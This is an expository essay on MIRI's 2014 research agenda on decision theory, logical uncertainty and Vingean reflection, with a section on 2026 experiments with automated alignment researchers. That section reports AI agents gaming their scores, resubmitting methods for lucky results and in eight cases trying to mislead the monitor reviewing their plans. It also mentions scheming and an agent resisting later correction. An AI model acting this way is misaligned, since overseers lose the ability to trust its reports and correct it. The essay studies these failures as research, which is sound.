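Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test for it comes out positive for 90% of those who are ill and 9% of those who are healthy. Among 1,000 people, about 9 are ill and test positive, while about 89 are healthy and test positive, so a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. For large problems, this exact calculation takes too long. But people who know how to do it can have a machine compute better and better approximations, and can check the machine on problems small enough to calculate exactly.

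People who do not know the rule could only ask a machine for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and they might well be satisfied if it told them that the patient was 90% likely to be ill. Soares and Fallenstein thought that researchers on logical uncertainty were in this position in 2014. They write that it was not yet clear what properties people should want in an agent's starting probabilities for mathematical statements, so nobody could have told a machine what to look for.

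The original text also considers an objection that Soares and Fallenstein dropped from the revision. Designers could build a system whose decisions are good enough, confine it to matters on which they trust it, and let it work out a better decision theory. It could do this by asking how people would have wanted it to decide, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Soares and Fallenstein reply that "modern knowledge is not sufficient even for an indirect approach". They do not require a complete theory, only enough understanding of the obstacles to be highly confident that the system will carry out the indirect procedure correctly. They do not say how anyone could tell when people understood enough.

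The weak step in this argument is the inference that people who cannot state a task also cannot judge the result. An editor can tell a good translation from a bad one without a theory of translation. So the argument is convincing where people would fail to recognise a wrong answer, but much less convincing where they can check answers without a theory.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

By 2026, people could try delegation on real systems. Most of the experiments described here came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, or from its fellowship programme. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced several faults in language models with very little human help, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth.

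In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a harder problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise machines more intelligent than themselves. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), presents the work as a test of whether language models can help to align themselves.

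Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

However, when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On one set of mathematics questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. The researchers had defined the task by a score that left out part of what they wanted. They could see this because they knew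 what the experiment was for, which supports Soares and Fallenstein's point about understanding a task before handing it over.

### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran a broader test, which they published in August. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request), and assigned each one a small open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each fault, the experiment went as follows:

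1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model.
4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
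5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and checked that it had not become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents saw the scores but never the test questions, and then tried again.

The score is the share of the safety gap that the method closes:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

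If a model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, the method closes 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one easy score.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. They closed 82% for deception and 41% for power seeking. The agents did more than fit the benchmarks they were optimising. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them nearly always did better than the untrained model under Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to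 provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

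The headline figures for deception need the same care. Anthropic's 85% for the agents is an average over the best methods from several runs, while its 20% for the human researchers is an average over all their proposals. The agents' best method was about 20% better than the best human one.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, and the released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72%. This is the nearest thing to an early system helping to align its successor. But Chen and colleagues measured both models only on the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result does not show that a small set of training examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's procedure.

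### Whether these were the tasks people had to keep

Soares and Fallenstein would have expected people to be able to delegate most of this work. In Chen's experiment, people had already decided which faults mattered and what counted as an improvement, and the agents looked for ways to raise a score. This task was much closer to finding better approximations to a known rule than to working out what the rule should be, and nobody asked the agents which decision theory a machine should use.

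The results count against the claim that people need a solid theoretical understanding of a task before they hand it over. Sycophancy and deception have no universally accepted formal definitions, but Chen and colleagues succeeded using sets of test cases and scoring rules. For faults that people can recognise in a model's answers, a reasonably varied set of benchmarks was enough, without the theory that Soares and Fallenstein considered necessary.

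We learn less from the experiment about the danger of giving such work to a deceptive agent. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. But Chen and colleagues write that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic notes that the attempts still tended to appear in the model's written reasoning, where a monitor can find them, and that this might not be true of future models.

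They also say that their findings may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some faults are so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them, so the agents have no score to improve.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, examine this harder kind of research, in which people have to judge the results for themselves. They expect it to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and they give four reasons why this problem would be worse in research done by AI than by humans. Training and selection favour work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems also make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for, and may offer arguments that people cannot evaluate. Finally, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

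If five independent reviewers each miss a certain flaw one time in five, all of them miss it about once in 3,000 times. If the reviewers are copies that always fail together, they miss it one time in five, and a team that assumed independence would be far too confident. None of the four reasons requires an agent that wants to deceive anyone, so they extend Soares and Fallenstein's worry to honest systems. They also apply to decision theory and logical uncertainty, where a reviewer has no benchmark to consult.

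Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do such work reliably. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes getting there in stages, using automated researchers first for experimental work, including work on better ways to evaluate AI research. Its analysis changes when the AI systems might be scheming (only pretending to be aligned). Wen and colleagues, who study how to train strong models with weak supervision, similarly hope that a general solution would let people begin to delegate research that no score can grade.

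This is close to the plan that Soares and Fallenstein rejected in 2014, in which a system that people trust on some matters helps them with the rest. The plan was more plausible by 2026, because AI systems could do research that people knew how to measure. But there was still no way to get from there to research that people cannot measure.

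## Decision theory and logical uncertainty

In 2014, researchers had not agreed on what a right answer would look like in decision theory or logical uncertainty, so nobody could score work on either. Soares and Fallenstein saw this as a reason to start with these problems, because if a machine will make decisions where people cannot watch it, its designers need to know what they mean by a good decision.

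### Actions that an agent will not take

In principle, an agent can make the best decision by listing its available actions, working out what would happen if it took each of them, and taking the one with the highest expected utility. The hard part is defining what "would happen" means.

The trouble is clearest for a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose such a program manages some shares in a deterministic world and is going to sell them. To choose, it has to compare selling with keeping, so it needs a description of a world in which it keeps the shares. But its code and the laws of physics together lead to the sale, so any such description must change something. A theory of counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened) has to specify what changes and what stays the same.

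*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines the two standard decision theories in philosophy. In evidential decision theory, the agent supposes it has learned that it will take an action, updates its probabilities as it would on any other evidence, and judges how good the expected outcome is.

Causal decision theory treats an action more like an intervention from outside. Judea Pearl's formal version uses a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, the agent deletes every arrow leading into it, sets the action, and follows the remaining arrows forward. Everything the action does not cause keeps its old probability. Causal decision theory is the academic standard, and statisticians and economists rely on the same kind of reasoning.

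### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The two theories disagree when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game, two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. These are one player's scores:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Both players are the same deterministic program. Each knows this, and each cares only about its own score.

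A causal reasoner starts from the fact that its choice cannot physically affect the other player's. It therefore gives the other player some fixed probability *q* of cooperating, and calculates:

- cooperating: 2 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q
- defecting: 3 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 2q + 1

Defecting is worth one point more whatever *q* is, so the program defects. Its copy does the same calculation and also defects, and each scores 1. If the program had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated too, and each would have scored 2. Soares and Fallenstein think the program's mistake is to keep *q* fixed while varying its choice. The two programs can't act differently, so scores of 3 and 0 are impossible.

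Many decision theorists hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, because whatever the other player does, the agent does better by defecting. Soares and Fallenstein answer that somebody who can rewrite one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect, but somebody writing the program that both players will run should make it cooperate. MIRI was asking what sort of program to write, and even a causal reasoner would write one that cooperates, because the programmer's choice causes both players' moves.

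Perfect copies are rare, but the argument does not need them. Let *p* be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's. If the agent conditions on its own choice, as an evidential reasoner does, it gets:

- cooperating: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- defecting: 1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better when 2p is greater than 3 − 2p, which means when *p* is greater than 0.75.

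| Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A causal reasoner defects in every row. The 98% case comes from the agenda's question of what to do about an opponent that behaves like the agent only 98% of the time. For the 90% case, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its choice 90% of the time.

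### Why conditioning was not enough

Evidential decision theory gives the answer that Soares and Fallenstein want in the dilemma, but they reject it, partly because it can fail completely. An agent with an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action it won't take. Conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability, so the agent cannot evaluate those actions.

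A little randomness does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays disturbed its circuits. If it conditions on taking the best action, it concludes that the rays have hit it and that it should pay a large sum to have itself reset. It then counts that payment against the best action, even though the action would not cause the disturbance.

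They also describe a form of blackmail that works on evidential reasoners. An agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message asking the agent for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this.

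An evidential reasoner that receives the message concludes that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. Because it would pay, it receives the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and its expected loss is about $100.2 million. An agent that refuses receives the message only if there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

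Causal reasoners refuse to pay, so each theory fails in a case that the other handles well. In the dilemma, the two choices agree because one algorithm produces both. In the blackmail case, paying is correlated with good news only because of the researcher's rule for sending messages. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a method that accounts for what an algorithm's output implies elsewhere without relying on other correlations. They said the missing piece was a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would specify what else would be different if a given algorithm gave a different output. A shorter version of the paper uses the word "counterpossibles", because the agent has to suppose something logically impossible.

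### A flaw the agent would not repair

Soares and Fallenstein argue that if programmers gave an intelligent agent causal decision theory and left it to correct the theory's flaws, the agent would fix only part of the problem, even though it would have a motive to improve the way it makes decisions.

Suppose a causal agent knows that somebody is about to copy it and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will become a program that cooperates, because this causes both copies to cooperate and earns it 2 points instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it won't, even though its preferences are the same, because it believes it can no longer influence the copy. In general, a causal agent would rewrite itself to do well in problems of this kind that start after the rewrite, but would still do badly in those that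 started before it.

This matters because anyone who has the agent's original source code can create a problem that starts before the agent rewrites itself. In another example, a researcher with the original code can release a computer virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the agent seems sure to pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would never pay.

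The agent should commit never to pay the researcher, because the researcher would foresee this from the agent's original code and not release the virus. But an agent that uses causal decision theory believes that the researcher's prediction depends on a separate copy of its code, which it can't influence. If it expects to face the virus anyway, committing never to pay would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Under some assumptions, it would pay $49 million to avoid making that commitment.

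An agent has to judge any change to its decision procedure with the procedure it already has, so it may mistake an improvement for an error. This is a better reason for people to work on decision theory themselves than the general warning about delegating tasks they cannot yet state.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the blog Less Wrong in 2009. Part of the idea is that an agent should choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make, before it takes its actual observation into account. In the blackmail case, suppose the researcher has the agent's current code and the agent gets no chance to rewrite itself. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays because paying is cheaper than not paying. The researcher can predict this and so releases the virus. An updateless agent compares the policies of always paying, which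 leads to blackmail, and never paying, which doesn't. It refuses to pay even if it sees the virus.

Choosing policies does not help a causal agent when the researcher has only its original code, because the agent still regards the researcher's copy as separate. Dai's theory therefore also has the agent treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. In the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, the agent cooperates out of self-interest, because both players score 2 if the algorithm outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect".

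Soares and Fallenstein could not turn this into a complete definition. They first considered adding logical links to Pearl's graphs, with the agent's algorithm as a node that affects every place where it runs. But nobody knew how to draw such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world. That would require a way to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language, and to represent an opponent that copies the agent only 80% of the time.

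Their other approach replaces the graph with a search for proofs:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome and go through the policies one at a time. For each, look for a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers) that if the agent's algorithm outputs this policy, this outcome follows.
3. Return the first policy that has such a proof. If there is none, go on to the next outcome.

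In the virus case, the best outcome is a loss of zero. The search ends when it finds a proof that refusing to pay leads to this outcome. No such proof exists for paying, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay.

No one could run this definition as a program, because no computer can always tell whether a proof exists. The definition can also give wrong answers. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Take a program that always prints "low", in a world where printing "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program does not print "medium", and therefore also that if it did print "medium", the result would be worth 3. If the search tries "medium" before "high", it returns "medium" as the program's best policy.

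This mistake cannot happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If it found a proof that it would not choose a certain policy, it would choose that policy, so no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent. But the procedure has other problems. In one game, a person and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. A person who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor can write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it earns less because of its ability to predict.

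Soares and Fallenstein admit that there may be no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares later built functional decision theory on the idea of choosing an algorithm's output. According to MIRI's *New paper*, an agent should ask "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's article, and one referee explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is wrong.

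### Programs that read each other's code

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and others made more definite progress on a narrower problem, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest way to get cooperation is to submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but then a single changed character in the other player's code prevents cooperation.

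Bárász and others used programs that act on what they can prove about each other, and wrote a working version in Haskell. One program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, provided that what it proves is true. Two copies of it cooperate with each other by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

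Soares and Fallenstein cite this result as one of their reasons for optimism. It partly answers the agenda's question about what counts as a copy, because two programs can cooperate without having the same code. But it requires the opponent's complete source code and proofs about what the opponent will do. It does not cover an opponent that matches the agent 98% of the time for reasons the agent can only estimate.

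### Whether causal reasoning is good enough

Decision theory passes the agenda's test of focus only if people can build a smarter-than-human system without solving decision theory's open problems. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was possible because causal reasoning seemed powerful enough to support such a system. But they thought the system could then systematically act in undesirable ways, even if its goals were good.

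They do not argue that causal reasoning is powerful enough, but the claim is plausible. Economists and statisticians already do a lot with causal reasoning, and designing a factory or a drug does not usually involve anyone predicting the designer's choices.

The blackmail examples show how a causal reasoner could act in undesirable ways. An AI system's developers have its source code, which could let them predict what it will do, and other people might steal the code. A system that gives in to anyone who can predict it does not reliably pursue its goals, so it isn't aligned in the agenda's sense.

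The dilemma against a copy is weaker evidence, because it assumes players that care only about their own scores. Copies of an aligned system would have the same goal. If each copy wants the highest total score, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, one defection is worth 3, and mutual defection is worth 2. Cooperating is then worth one point more whatever the other copy does, so a causal reasoner cooperates. The dilemma remains for systems with different goals, such as the AI systems of rival companies.

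None of the examples shows how much harm a causal agent would do in practice. Their blackmailers never lie and predict perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein chose these conditions because extreme cases are useful for testing a definition, but real blackmailers would be less reliable. It is also unclear why programmers could not just add a rule against paying blackmailers. They could certainly do so before launch. After launch, the agent might resist the change, as in the case of the researcher with the original code, so the strength of this argument depends on whether people can correct a running system.

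### Knowing the machine but not its output

Counterfactuals about an algorithm's output are partly a problem about logic. An agent whose code will make it sell its shares may consider "what if I kept the shares?" before it has worked out that its code rules this out. Soares and Fallenstein therefore thought that a good theory of counterfactuals would need a theory of logical uncertainty.

The agenda illustrates logical uncertainty with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated chain of levers and ramps. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. An observer may be unsure which chute because she doesn't know which machine is in the box, and ordinary probability theory can deal with that. But she might know every part of the machine and still be unsure, because it is too complicated to work through. MIRI pointed out in its supporting paper on the topic, released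 in January 2015, that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it in the logician's sense, including "1 + 1 = 2". So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that this digit is a 7, without calculating anything. Only a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows everything that follows from what it knows, could meet this requirement. The statistician I. J. Good, who also wrote about the intelligence explosion, had recognised the problem by 1950.

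MIRI prioritized logical uncertainty because almost all of a superintelligence's reasoning would be logically uncertain. An agent faces this uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or of running a program. People can't check that an agent reasons well under logical uncertainty unless they know what good reasoning of this kind is.

### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

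The standard way to assign probabilities to sentences comes from Haim Gaifman's work in 1964. It starts from complete theories, each of which marks every sentence in a formal language as true or false, without contradictions. The reasoner gives each theory a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories in which it is true. Such a distribution is coherent, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation, for example, always add up to 1. There are many complete theories of arithmetic because, as Kurt Gödel showed, Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided.

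No real reasoner can do this, because it would have to know which theories are free of contradictions. Soares and Fallenstein suggest keeping each assignment of true and false to sentences until a contradiction turns up in it. Suppose a reasoner considers two sentences, "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1". At first it gives each of the four combinations of true and false a weight of 1/4, so each sentence has a probability of 1/2. It then notices that the program prints only one number, so it discards the combination in which both sentences are true and gives the other three a weight of 1/3 each. Each sentence now has a probability of 1/3, although the reasoner hasn't run the program.

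The agenda calls the starting weights a logical prior, and choosing them was the harder part. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and others defined a prior with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer program can approximate it, even if the program is allowed to improve its estimates for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the wider conflict that Sawin and Demski found. The following four properties are incompatible:

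- A computer program can approximate the ideal beliefs better and better over time.
- The ideal beliefs are coherent, at least in a very weak sense.
- The reasoner is never completely certain about a sentence unless there is a proof or disproof of it.
- As the reasoner sees every example of a true general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", its confidence in the claim approaches certainty.

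All four sound reasonable, so researchers could not simply ask for everything they wanted in a logical prior.

### Logical induction

MIRI's researchers then split the problem in two. They wanted a reasoner to recognise relations between sentences, such as that two sentences can't both be true, before it could settle either one. They also wanted it to use statistics when it had nothing better, for example by giving about a 10% probability to the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, from 2016, reported that the researchers could achieve each goal separately but found it difficult to achieve both at once.

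Garrabrant and colleagues got both in September 2016, by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

1. For every sentence there is a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 70%, anyone can buy or sell its share for 70 cents.
2. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to its list of proven sentences.
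3. Traders, which are computer programs, look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell. They can take longer to think each day, but only within limits that computer scientists call polynomial time.
4. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. To judge this, one considers every assignment of true and false that the proven sentences have not yet ruled out.

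The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call any reasoner that satisfies it a logical inductor. The criterion also works with other limits on the traders' computing time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restates the criterion and describes the choice of polynomial time as not crucial.

The criterion is powerful because a trader can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing anything about the subject. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 70 cents. One of them must turn out to be worth $1, so the trader makes 30 cents. If prices like these kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow forever, which the criterion forbids. A trader could also profit if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, by buying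 low and selling high each time. So the price of every sentence eventually settles.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation by any efficient trader, and then proved that ten more follow. For instance, a logical inductor's beliefs are coherent in the long run. If a program's outputs always fall in some range, the inductor learns this without running the program on every input. It also expects its future beliefs to be better than its present ones.

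There is a share for every sentence, including "today's price of this share is less than 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false, and they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that between the prices at which it buys and those at which it sells, there is always one at which it does nothing.

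"Logical Induction" uses the same idea to build a logical inductor. The algorithm considers more traders each day from a list of all the efficient ones. It limits how much each trader can lose, gives smaller weights to traders further down the list, and adds up their orders. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can make at most a tiny profit.

The algorithm is not practical. The paper calls the running time of logical inductors "abysmal". Nobody can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one question, such as a particular conjecture. Nor can anyone calculate in general how long it will take to become confident of a provable sentence. If someone could, they could wait that long and then check the sentence's price. A low price would mean that the sentence had no proof, so they could decide whether any sentence is provable, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

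These results fall short of the agenda's goal in a more serious way. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so it allows any number of mistakes over any finite period. If someone changed a logical inductor's prices to nonsense for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what it means for an agent's reasoning to be "reliable and trustworthy", and the criterion sets a standard for the long run but not for an agent that has to make an important decision on a particular day.

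Logical induction did not supply the missing theory of counterfactuals either. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind. Mathematicians have since proved the theorem, so in strict logic anything would follow if it were false. While such a question is open, a logical inductor has to allow for both answers, and its beliefs about what would follow are probably sensible, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this. An agent that considers an action it won't take faces much the same problem, which they left open.

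### A reasoner inside the world it reasons about

Logical uncertainty also bears on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Suppose a robot had an exact description of the whole world, including its own code. It could try to predict tomorrow by simulating the world, but the simulation would have to include the robot running it and finish before tomorrow. In general this is impossible, so the robot would still be uncertain about the future. Because it had no doubts about any physical fact, all of that uncertainty would be logical. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that for an agent inside its environment, reasoning about the environment is inherently reasoning under logical uncertainty.

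So an agent like this cannot directly use Solomonoff's method, which assumes unlimited computing power and a predictor outside the world. Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as a similar method for reasoners with limited computing power. Their algorithm combines the advice of many small programs, as Solomonoff's does, but each program only has to detect an error in the current prices, not predict the whole world. Even if the theorem prover supplied only statements such as "sentence 8517 is false", without explaining what sentence 8517 means, the algorithm would still arrive at accurate beliefs about arithmetic.

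The method could also work outside mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested using some basic sentences to represent the pixels of a webcam image and others to represent mathematical statements, so that a single reasoner learns about both. They left the details for later work. Building such a reasoner would still not answer the agenda's questions about naturalized induction, such as which possible worlds contain a given agent.

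## Vingean reflection: reasoning about a more capable successor

An agent may have to reason about other reasoners, including ones it has built. Soares and Fallenstein expected people to first build a generally intelligent system, which would then create a superintelligence. The superintelligence would be only as reliable as the initial system's reasoning about what it was making.

Soares and Fallenstein did not think existing methods for checking software could be extended to reasoning about a more capable successor. They compare a military drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers could use program verification to make sure the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general has far more autonomy and more ways to affect the future, and would come up with strategies nobody expected.

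MIRI released a supporting report on the problem, *Vingean Reflection*, in January 2015. In it, Fallenstein and Soares aimed to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, even if those versions are far more intelligent than the agent.

### What the builder cannot know

A builder cannot judge a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation it might face and checking that each action is acceptable. A builder that could do this would already know all of its successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had emphasised in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of agents smarter than themselves.

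A builder therefore has to judge its successor more abstractly, which the agenda calls Vingean reflection. People have done this in at least one narrow case. According to *Vingean reflection*, a short online article, the programmers of Deep Blue decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov. They understood how it searched the tree of possible games, which justified their belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end.

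Under this principle, a builder can still check a successor's work afterwards. Factoring 8,051 is tedious, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. A builder could therefore have its successor submit each action for approval, along with its reasons. This works if the successor can wait and the builder can follow the reasons, but an AI commanding an army could not fight a war that way. The problem is how to approve the successor once, in advance, for actions that nobody has listed. For that, the builder needs a general statement that any action the successor takes will have an acceptable result.

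### Why MIRI started with proofs

According to the blog post *AI reflection problem*, Yudkowsky had spoken about the problem at the Singularity Summit in 2011. He wanted an AI that could prove things about its own proofs and use them to rewrite itself, without losing any of its ability to rewrite itself again.

Soares and Fallenstein give a practical reason for working with proofs. When people want extremely high reliability, for example in autopilot software, they often use formal logic, and an artificial agent might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself. Soares and Fallenstein expected the agent to do most of its reasoning under logical uncertainty and to reserve something like formal verification for critical decisions.

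An agent that rewrites itself many times needs far more confidence in each change than good human judgement usually provides. If it makes a billion changes, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

Soares and Fallenstein recognised that studying Vingean reflection might seem premature without a general theory of logical uncertainty. They also admitted that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would reason well about its successors. But human designers make mistakes, and mistakes would matter most in reasoning about successors, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted to check that reasoning specifically. They also hoped the work would show what a theory of logical uncertainty must be able to do.

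### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent controls the valves of a water tank that must not overflow. It reasons in a formal theory T, which contains basic arithmetic and a description of the tank. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that the tank will not overflow as a result. The agent has the opportunity to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. This looks like a change that any sensible agent should accept, but the agent cannot prove that it is safe:

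1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that every action the successor takes will be safe.
3. Suppose the successor takes some action *b*. From step 1, the agent can conclude that T proves "*b* is safe".
4. The agent now has to get from "T proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe". If it is to do this for actions it has not examined, T must prove, for every statement X of this kind, "if T proves X, then X".
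5. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if T already proves X.
6. So the agent can complete step 4 only for actions that it could prove safe one by one. By the Vingean principle, it cannot do this in advance for everything a smarter successor might do.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The argument is short:

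1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X".
2. Make a new theory by adding to T the assumption that X is false. The new theory proves that T does not prove X, since otherwise X would be true.
3. If T does not prove X, the new theory is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of X in T.
4. The new theory therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent.
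5. Since assuming that X is false leads to a contradiction, T proves X.

Designers cannot fix this by adding the missing rule to the theory. If T proved "if T proves X, then X" for every X, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every X. An agent with complete trust in its own proofs would approve any action, because it could prove even "it is safe to open all the valves and leave them open".

The same theorem helped the two programs that cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Each acts on a proof about the other, so it is provable that if there is a proof that they both cooperate, then they do. It follows by Löb's theorem that they both cooperate. The programs need the rule only for this one statement, which they make true by acting on its proof. The agent with the tank needs the rule for all the successor's actions, and a proof that an action is safe has no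 effect on whether the water stays in the tank.

*a simple model of the loebstacle* tests whether the helpful use of Löb's theorem extends to successors. It models a chain of agents that can quit, continue the chain or "explode". In some versions, the theorem gives the agents the trust they need to continue. But the trust fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it has a correct belief about what continuing leads to. The post concludes that this is not a robust foundation for Vingean reflection.

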